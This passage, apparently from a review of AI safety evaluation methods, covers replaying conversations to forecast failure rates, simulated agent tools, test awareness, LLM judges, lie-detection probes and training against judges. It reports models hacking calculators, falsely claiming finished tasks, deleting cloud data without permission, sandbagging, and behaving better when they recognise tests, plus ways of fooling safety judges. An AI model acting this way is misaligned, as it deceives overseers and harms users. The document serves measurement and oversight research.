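Replay can give inaccurate estimates because the prefixes differ from those the new model will receive, or because the simulated product differs from the real one. The researchers separated these two sources of error for GPT-5.4 once they had prefixes from its own conversations.

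| Rates compared | What differs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2 prefixes, and on GPT-5.4 prefixes | Prefixes | Prefix shift |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.4 prefixes, and in real use | Simulated and real product | Environment |
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2 prefixes, and in real use | Both | Full forecast |

Each error is expressed as the larger rate divided by the smaller, so forecasting half the true rate and forecasting twice the true rate both count as an error of 2. Before this conversion, the full ratio is exactly the product of the ratios for prefix shift and the environment. If prefix shift halves a rate and the environment doubles it, the errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

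The prefix errors were small. With a perfect simulation of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the average prefix ratio among failures lay between about 0.4 and 2.5 in every category. The ratios for individual prefixes could be far more extreme.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The forecast for calculator hacking was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation predicted a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled. Prefix shift can account for a factor of at most 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

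Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a sampling system that differed from the one serving real users, which they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a search repeated weeks later may return different results. Errors of this kind would remain even if the two models were identical and every density ratio equalled 1, so they do not depend on overlap.

The decomposition measures prefix shift inside the faulty simulation. Where the simulation suppresses a behaviour, both replayed rates are low, and their ratio may be a poor guide to how prefixes affect that behaviour in the real product. The comparison also does not separate the effect of GPT-5.2's replies from other changes between the two periods. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December and January, and the GPT-5.4 ones from two weeks in March.

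In a typical category, the rate varied more between weeks of a single deployment than between successive deployments, although the largest changes were between deployments. Some of the weekly variation coincided with updates to the system prompt. The researchers had sampled from long periods to get a broad range of conversations, but concluded that using the most recent traffic might have been better.

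OpenAI later changed how it makes these forecasts. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares simulations of the new and old models on the same GPT-5.5 prefixes. Distortion from the environment cancels only if it changes both models' rates by the same factor. The method forecast about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but 40% more sexual content. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, the median error fell to 1.2, though that figure covers only disallowed content. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the pipeline had changed too much since then.

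### Much older prefixes

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's recent conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats. Because these prefixes come from different users and from models several generations older, they are a much harder test of prefix shift than the move from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

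The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. Forecasts made with WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For ordinary chat, then, two to three years of change in users and models made the forecasts less accurate, but they still had some value.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* The correlation between rates on WildChat and rates in real use was 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the old WildChat prefixes at about the same rate as in real use, although nobody had seen this behaviour when people wrote the prompts. A replay can therefore reveal a new failure if old prompts are enough to trigger it.

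In the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure must be based on a different kind of average from the rest of the analysis, because Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of 3.6 for all the misalignment categories, most of which are agentic. It is still plausible that errors were larger for agentic work, because about two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had no more than two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting.

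WildChat users also volunteered to make their conversations public, so the collection may contain fewer sensitive uses. Outside evaluators usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

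### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent's next turn may involve hundreds of commands, and each result affects what the agent does afterwards. To avoid running an unreleased model on live systems, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, using GPT-5.4's recorded work to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5.

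The simulator could read the original run and return the recorded result when the new agent issued the same command. It could also execute commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time of that run. It had a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services.

To test realism, the researchers showed another model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. If this judge could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% with all of them. In later tests with different models, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

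The researchers note that the recorded run helps less when the new agent takes a different path. This is the overlap problem applied to tool outputs. The simulator has real outputs only for commands that the old agent ran, and it must execute the other commands or invent their outputs. A plausible invented output may pass the realism test and still lead to the wrong failure rate. Unexpected tool errors often lead agents to misbehave, so a simulator that produced them too rarely would make the agent look too safe, even though most runs would look realistic.

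Some evidence suggests that the forecasts are still useful. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own tasks gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal tasks in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the two counts are independent, the 95% confidence interval from sampling error alone is roughly 30% to 69%. The comparison also depends on both models treating the replay as real work.

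### Models that recognise a test

Every bound on a target's failure rate assumes that the target gives the same distribution of responses in testing and in use. If the distributions differ, with π(y | x, test) in testing and π(y | x, live) in use, an evaluator who runs the target or calculates its log-probabilities learns only the first. The largest ratio of the tested target's response probabilities to the reference's could be 1, with no failures in either, while the live failure rate was anywhere from 0 to 1.

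Treating the cue as part of the context leads to the same conclusion. If every test contains a cue that reveals it is a test, the data contain no contexts without that cue, so every live context has an infinite ratio. The model's awareness of being tested works like the hidden triggers discussed earlier, except that the trigger is the absence of an evaluator.

Replay removes many of the usual cues that a conversation is a test, because the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole conversations as tests or real use. It classed 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of those from standard evaluations. The standard evaluations often contained obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying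 out the model or doing schoolwork.

GPT-5.2's own reasoning gave similar results. It explicitly treated the conversation as an alignment test in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 27% in a set of tests for scheming. But in these comparisons GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations, so they do not show whether a new model would detect that another model had written the replies attributed to it.

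In the GPT-6 Astra replay, the agents continued work started by a mixture of other models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs. Because other models produced the original runs, part of the gap may reflect Astra's general tendency to consider whether it is being tested. OpenAI therefore considers the 42.6% from the realism test more informative. It also found that general reasoning about grading and oversight was almost equally common in real and simulated traffic.

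Astra showed awareness of being tested in about 5,200 tasks, or 9.6%. If recognition were unrelated to failure, the measured failure rate would still be about 90% of the true one, even if Astra behaved perfectly in every task it recognised as a test. But serious failures are so rare that recognition in a few particular tasks could hide most of them. The two models' counts of serious misbehaviour differed by only 39. When OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than the other model. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, unless Astra recognised tests without mentioning it.

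Other recent models do change their behaviour when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single environment, and its author calls the results tentative. But if a developer measured the 7% rate with the line and users saw the 34% rate without it, the true rate would be almost five times the estimate, even though the model was the same and the prompt nearly so.

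Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its performance in opposite directions, so an evaluator who knows only that a model suspects a test can't tell which way to adjust the score.

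Published safety reports often leave out this effect. In its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked internal signs of test awareness to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report how much those choices changed or in which direction. Replay is one way to find out, because the developer can compare the forecast with real traffic after release.

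### New abilities and rare failures

The prefix error of at most 2.5 applies to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, neighbouring versions of one product that served much the same users through the same chat interface. The study also left out conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do. If a new version can work for days or control a user's computer, people will give it tasks that do not appear in the old records.

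OpenAI met this problem when using a new model built for long-running work inside the company. After incidents with the model, OpenAI paused its internal use and built new tests from the failures it had observed. It concluded that test runs should be as long as runs in real use. Replaying the last turn of shorter conversations would not meet that condition, however small the shift between their prefixes.

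Replaying a single turn also leaves out how the user and the new model would influence each other over the rest of the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. This suggests that replaying a single turn may be enough for ordinary chat, but the experiments did not involve users adapting to a very different model.

The number of replayed conversations limits how rare a failure a replay can detect. OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Sampling from an altered copy of the target model does not help if the recorded conversations lack the prefix that leads to the failure.

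The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold. The researchers found no new kind in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, and concluded that none occurred more than about three times in 100,000. That conclusion assumes their automated search never misses a behaviour with at least ten examples in the sample. The only support for this assumption is that the search retrospectively found one fairly common failure, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

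## Judges calibrated on the reference model's outputs

Replay supplies responses from the target, but a judge calibrated on the reference's outputs may not grade the target's well. Developers replace their models often, so a judge soon has to grade text from models that did not exist when the judge was tested. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) calls a judge's ability to handle newer models' answers future-proofing, and its ability to handle older models' answers backward-compatibility.

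### When the same words mean different things

Until now, harm has been a fixed function of the context and the response. It can also depend on facts that the judge does not see, such as whether an agent really ran a command or what a model believed when it answered. Let m_π(x, y) be the average harm of response y in context x when the target writes it, and let m_μ(x, y) be the average harm when the reference writes the same words. The judge's average error on the target then splits exactly:

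E_π[h − g] = E_μ[w · (m_μ − g)] + E_π[m_π − m_μ]

The term weighted by w is the error from text that the judge grades badly and the target writes more often than the reference does. The judge that mistook every false assurance for a safe answer made this kind of error, and a limit on the density ratio also limits the resulting error. The other term arises when the same words are more harmful coming from the target than from the reference, and no ratio between the probabilities of texts limits it.

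Suppose two coding agents end every task with the message "All tests pass." The message is false in 1% of the reference's tasks and 20% of the target's, because the agent skipped the tests. A judge that reads only the final message receives identical text from both agents, so every density ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is zero. Calibrating the judge on the reference gives an estimated failure rate of 1% for the target, when the true rate is 20%.

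If the judge can see the command log, a message sent after a test run and the same message sent without one become different outputs. The target produces the output without a run 20 times as often as the reference model does. A judge that reads the logs correctly will judge both agents correctly. If it misreads some logs, its average error on the target is at most 20 times its average error on the reference model.

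Some labels depend on what a model believes, which logs of its outputs may not record. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false, so the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. To find lies, they asked a question neutrally to record what the model believed, asked it again under pressure and compared the answers. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. An evaluator cannot reuse such a label for a second model that writes the same sentence, because the second model may believe something else.

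### Testing transport on the target's outputs

Transport, the condition that E_π[h − g] = 0, can hold even if the judge makes many mistakes. Landesberg and Narayan test it separately for each target. Experts grade a random sample of the target's outputs, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's calibrated score from each grade. If the mean of these residuals differs from zero, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating on the target's own outputs or not reporting a figure for that target.

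In their chatbot benchmark, a calibration based on the reference's answers passed the test for three targets: the clone, the model with a changed system prompt and the larger model. It failed for the deliberately unhelpful model, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p < 0.001). Because the labels measure quality, the negative sign means the judge was far too generous.

Overlap in exact wording did not predict whether the judge's calibration would carry over. The changed prompt and the larger model had almost as little overlap with the reference as the unhelpful model did, yet the calibration carried over to them. A judge can stay calibrated on unfamiliar sentences if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on them as before.

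Landesberg and Narayan report a corrected score of about 0.48 for the unhelpful model, compared with about 0.75 for the others, and conclude that the ranking still holds. But 0.48 is probably the judge's uncorrected estimate. If it were the corrected score, the judge would originally have given the model 0.79 and ranked it first. The judge could then have ordered at most 60% of the pairs correctly, but the paper reports 94%. The true score is more likely to be about 0.17.

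They also found that a judge can overrate its own work. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own code, with unit tests as the ground truth, the mean residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006). They advise against letting a model grade itself without such an audit.

### How much a small audit can detect

Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 expert labels per target. That is more than enough to detect an error as large as 0.31, because even if the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.3, 50 labels would give a standard error of about 0.04.

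A judge's errors are much harder to detect when the harm is rare. In the medicine example, the judge's estimate for the successor was 2.5% instead of 4.4%. The mean residual is therefore 0.019, and the standard error is 0.022 with 50 labels and 0.011 with 200. An audit with 200 labels would pass this judge more often than not. The evaluator would need about 540 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the error. A confidence interval for the mean residual is more informative than a pass, because it shows how large an error the audit could have missed.

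The audit labels also make prediction-powered inference unbiased, because they come from the target. With 200 labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the average of the 200 expert grades alone. In this case, using a judge that misses half of the harm therefore reduces the standard error as much as adding about 140 labels would. Landesberg and Narayan still prefer not to report an estimate when the test fails, since the correction fixes only the mean.

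The judge's errors can average zero even when some are serious, as when ten missed lethal doses are offset by ten wrongly flagged jokes. Landesberg and Narayan propose sorting the outputs into ten groups by the judge's score and checking each group, which would reveal errors that cancel out between groups. This would not help much with a rare harm that the judge confidently passes, because those cases are mixed with thousands of harmless ones in the lowest-scoring group.

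If such a harm occurs once in 1,000 responses, a random sample of 200 labeled responses has an 82% chance of containing no case of it. An audit that finds no mistakes in 200 labels shows only that the judge errs on at most 1.5% of the target's outputs, with 95% confidence. The evaluator could label more of the outputs the judge is unsure about and give those labels proportionally less weight. This keeps the estimate unbiased and often makes it more precise, but it samples even fewer of the judge's confident mistakes.

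### Correcting for a different failure rate

Calibration can fail even if the judge treats each kind of response as it did before. A score of 0.7 might mean a 30% chance of harm among the reference's outputs and a higher chance among the outputs of a model that fails more often. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that does not depend on the reference's failure rate. The evaluator estimates the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If the judge flags a share p of the target's outputs, the estimate is

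V̂ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Landesberg and Narayan compared this correction with their own calibration of continuous scores, using 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers with known human preferences. The first answer won in about 51% of the test pairs. When it won in 30% of the calibration pairs, their method was off by −0.14, and at 70% it was off by +0.14. The correction's average bias stayed below 0.007. When the calibration data matched the test data, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 against the correction's 0.032.

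The correction still assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models. The simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* fixes them at 90% and 70% and varies only how often the correct label is positive in the calibration data. A new model's failures can also look different from the old model's. In the medicine example, the judge's sensitivity was 77% on the old model's outputs and 50% on the successor's. With the old figures, the correction gives 2.9%, which is better than the raw 2.5% but well short of 4.4%.

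### Safety judges and style

A successor often differs from its predecessor in style, and style affects some safety judges' verdicts. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 chatbot responses, half of them harmful, after another language model had rewritten them as bulleted lists, news reports and stories. A human annotator who had not seen the judges' verdicts labelled the rewritten versions and agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. Lists had little effect on the judges, but stories strongly affected some of them.

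| Judge | Harmful responses missed: original | As stories | Harmless responses flagged: original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage rests on 50 responses, so the largest change, 24 points, amounts to 12 responses. Even so, changes of this size could reverse a comparison. Suppose two models both give harmful responses 10% of the time, but one writes plainly and the other tells stories. The HarmBench classifier would flag 29% of the plain model's responses and 19% of the storytelling model's. Llama Guard 3 would flag 20% and 26%, so the two judges would rank the models' safety in opposite order.

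Rewriting a reply might change its content slightly, so *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) left 600 replies untouched and added a fixed passage before or after them. It tested eight judges, one of which only matched keywords, and counted how often the addition turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Most of the language-model judges rarely changed their verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed at most 1.2% of its verdicts, less than its ordinary variation between repeated runs.

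When a harmful reply began with a token refusal and then continued "purely hypothetically", the judge GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts from unsafe to safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. Taking the majority of three verdicts per reply only lowered GPT-4o-mini's figure to 18.2%, but a shorter grading prompt with an instruction to ignore tone and framing lowered it to 1.7%. Llama Guard 4 changed 12.3% of its correct verdicts when the reply had a preface about a university cybersecurity course.

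The judge's error rate also depended on which model wrote the reply. The token refusal misled GPT-4o-mini on 39% of the harmful replies from Vicuna-13B and 26% of those from Llama-2-7B, but on only 8% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An evaluator who measured the error rate on GPT-4's replies would have underestimated the rate for Vicuna's almost fivefold.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance on outputs from jailbreak attempts. Its dataset has 6,642 human labels for outputs that four models produced in response to plain harmful requests and several kinds of attack. After the researchers balanced harmful and harmless cases, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

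To save effort, the researchers had people label only the outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so these figures do not measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs. StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless case in the data, and similar judges tend to make similar mistakes. The same HarmBench classifier was right 83% of the time on the original responses used by Eiras and colleagues. The data also cannot show how much harm StrongREJECT missed, which is the error that would make a target look too safe.

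Many of the flagged outputs were false alarms. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently by mistake, since it also reports that the number of outputs falls as the harm rating rises.

Strong judges can agree closely about which models are worse. For a Bengali safety benchmark, *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) graded 15,822 responses with Claude Opus 4.7 and again with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The overall failure rates were 53.6% and 50.0%, and the two judges' per-model rates had a correlation of 0.989. The rates must have differed far more between models than between judges. But in the data used by Zhou and colleagues, the language-model judges called 93% to 100% of each model's harmful-labelled replies unsafe, and different judges picked different models as the safest.

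Agreement between judges is also weaker evidence that a judge is accurate than agreement with human labels. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request but disagreed with the human labels.

### Probes trained on another model's text

A developer can train a probe on the target model's activations, recorded while the target reads transcripts that another model wrote. This is often easier than getting the target to misbehave, but the target's activations when it reads another model's lie may differ from those when it tells a lie itself.

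Off-policy transcripts can also have cleaner labels. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) looked for models that deliberately underperform. The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to mathematics problems, some of which it had been instructed to do badly on. They had considered using the suspect models' own answers, but a model that is already sandbagging would supply bad examples of honest effort. However, Llama 3.1 8B is weaker than the suspect models, so its honest answers can resemble deliberate failure.

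Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared the two sources of data directly, using probes that detect when a chatbot hides or misstates facts from its instructions. They trained some probes on short answers written by people or frontier models, and others on longer answers that the model itself produced when prompted to lie or tell the truth. They then applied both kinds of probe to both kinds of answer.

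Probes trained and used on other models' answers separated lies from truth best, perhaps because those answers were shorter and cleaner. But when a probe trained on other models' answers was used on the target model's own, at settings that caught nearly all lies, it wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on the target's own answers also raised more false alarms on other models' answers, especially at 70 billion parameters. Training a probe on the same kind of answers it would grade therefore mattered more than whether the training data came from the target.

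An evaluator who counted flags as lies would greatly overestimate dishonesty in the first of these mismatched cases. The effect on training was smaller. At 70 billion parameters, models trained using any of the four combinations told undetected lies at about the same rate, because extra false alarms mainly sent more answers to a reliable grader. The probe also still worked well when the target had changed only a little. After training with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats, fitting a new probe to the trained model's activations gave the same rates of undetected lies, within the variation between runs.

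Training a detector on the target's own lies is not enough either to make it reliable on new kinds of lie. Hopkins and colleagues tested whether off-policy data explained the poor results of earlier lie detectors. They collected lies that models had told in 12 settings and fine-tuned the Gemma 3 models to recognise their own. On kinds of lie included in training, AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random truthful answer, rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning.

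The experiment did not include a matching detector trained on off-policy lies, so it does not measure how much worse a detector performs when trained on another model's data. It does show that the detectors mostly learned the surface features of each setting. A detector trained on lies about one denied ability also worked on lies about another, but detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging. A detector could therefore miss a new kind of lie from a successor model even if all its training examples came from that successor.

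### Targets trained against the judge

In all these cases, the target's writing changed for reasons unrelated to the judge. Developers also train models to score well with a judge, or pick the version that scores best, and both practices favor outputs that the judge mistakenly scores too high.

Suppose the judge in the three-outcome example catches wrong doses (harm A) but misses every false assurance (harm B). Training gives a reward of 0 for a wrong dose, 0.5 for a safe answer and 1 for a false assurance, which sounds helpful and raises no flag. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled to add up to 1.

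| | Reference | Trained, β = 0.1 | Trained, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98.9% | 86.9% | 4.3% |
| Harm A | 1.0% | 0.006% | below 0.001% |
| Harm B | 0.1% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 1.0% | 0.006% | below 0.001% |
| True failure rate | 1.1% | 13.1% | 95.7% |

With β = 0.1, the judge reports that training has nearly eliminated harm, while the true failure rate has risen twelvefold.

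The ratio limit on the judge's error still holds for the finished model. For β = 0.1, the largest ratio is 130 and the judge's average error is 0.001, so the limit is 0.13, which is exactly the error in the judge's estimate. With an ordinary successor, the error would reach this limit only by bad luck, but training against the judge tends to push the error there because it moves probability to the responses that the judge overrates.

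A developer who wants a guarantee before training does not know the final ratio, so they need to use all-policy concentrability instead. That coefficient is 1,000 in this example, so the upper bound on the judge's error is 1, which guarantees nothing.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study the general problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and prove that a low error on the training data does not guarantee that a policy optimised for the learned reward will do well. Without a limit on the policy, the judge's average error must be small compared with the probability of the rarest response the policy could adopt. In the three-outcome example, an average error well below 0.001 would be enough. The exact wording of a long answer can have a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁴, and no test could establish an error that small.

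Hollinsworth and colleagues measured what happens when a detector's misses affect training. A simulated cheap grader preferred lies to the truth, but a reliable grader took over whenever the detector flagged a lie. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies during grading, undetected lies made up 34% of the trained 1-billion-parameter model's responses and 14% of the 405-billion-parameter model's. Imitation contributed as well as reinforcement learning, since the models had first learned to imitate the preferred answers, and in the larger ones the rate was even higher after that stage than at the end of training. Still, a detector's miss rate on its own data was a poor guide to how often a model trained with it would lie undetected.

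Choosing between versions by their judge scores has a similar effect, even without training, because the version with the best score tends to be one whose failures the judge misses. Running the judge on more outputs would not change this, because the error comes from the judge, not from sampling. An audit can correct the error if experts grade the chosen version's outputs after it is selected.

Searching for harmful outputs exploits the judge's errors in the opposite direction. A common jailbreak method samples many responses to slightly altered prompts and keeps any that a judge flags as harmful. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this method had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after each method's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged outputs that people considered harmful.

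An optimiser can exploit some very simple errors in a judge. WildGuard missed 2% of harmful responses at first, but missed all of them when Eiras and colleagues added a long harmless answer after each one. A model trained to lower WildGuard's score would only have to learn to add similar harmless text.

### Retraining the judge as the target changes

Normally, a developer fits a reward model once, to pairs of responses from the starting model. A reward model with limited flexibility will make errors on some responses, and fitting it this way concentrates those errors on responses that the starting model rarely gives. Even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the starting model's responses may therefore fit the trained model's poorly. Ackermann and colleagues designed their reweighted reward model for this problem.

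The method pauses training after every 100,000 samples to refit the reward model with updated weights, and needs no new labels. A larger reward model judged the answers in place of humans, and the table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer in the dataset.

| Task and model | Standard training | Two reward models | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
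| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains for summaries are large, but the weights probably explain little of them. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times more likely under the current model would then count only 1.4% more than a pair with a ratio of 1. They also computed the ratio against a mixture of the old and current models, which caps it at 10 before they take the power, so no weight could exceed about 1.002.

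The method also changes the KL penalty at each pause to keep the model close to its most recent version instead of its starting point. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and adding the reweighted reward model raised it to 68.6%. With a third reward model, it reached 71.7%. These are single runs, and standard training in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between runs, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% could easily be chance.

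Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights only in a toy problem, where an action is a point on a plane. Standard training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, while refitting the reward model twice brought the policy close to optimal. For text, full weights would have the same variance that made reweighting fail on chatbot answers.

Collecting new labels from the current model avoids the weights, but it costs more, and the labels describe only what the model does at that stage. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that a standard training method can make the best responses exponentially rare while the average reward rises, even with an accurate reward and a KL penalty. In their construction, the starting model gives a best response at least a sixth of the time, and training recovers it after a long delay. Labels collected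 during that delay would contain almost none of the responses that the finished model gives most often.
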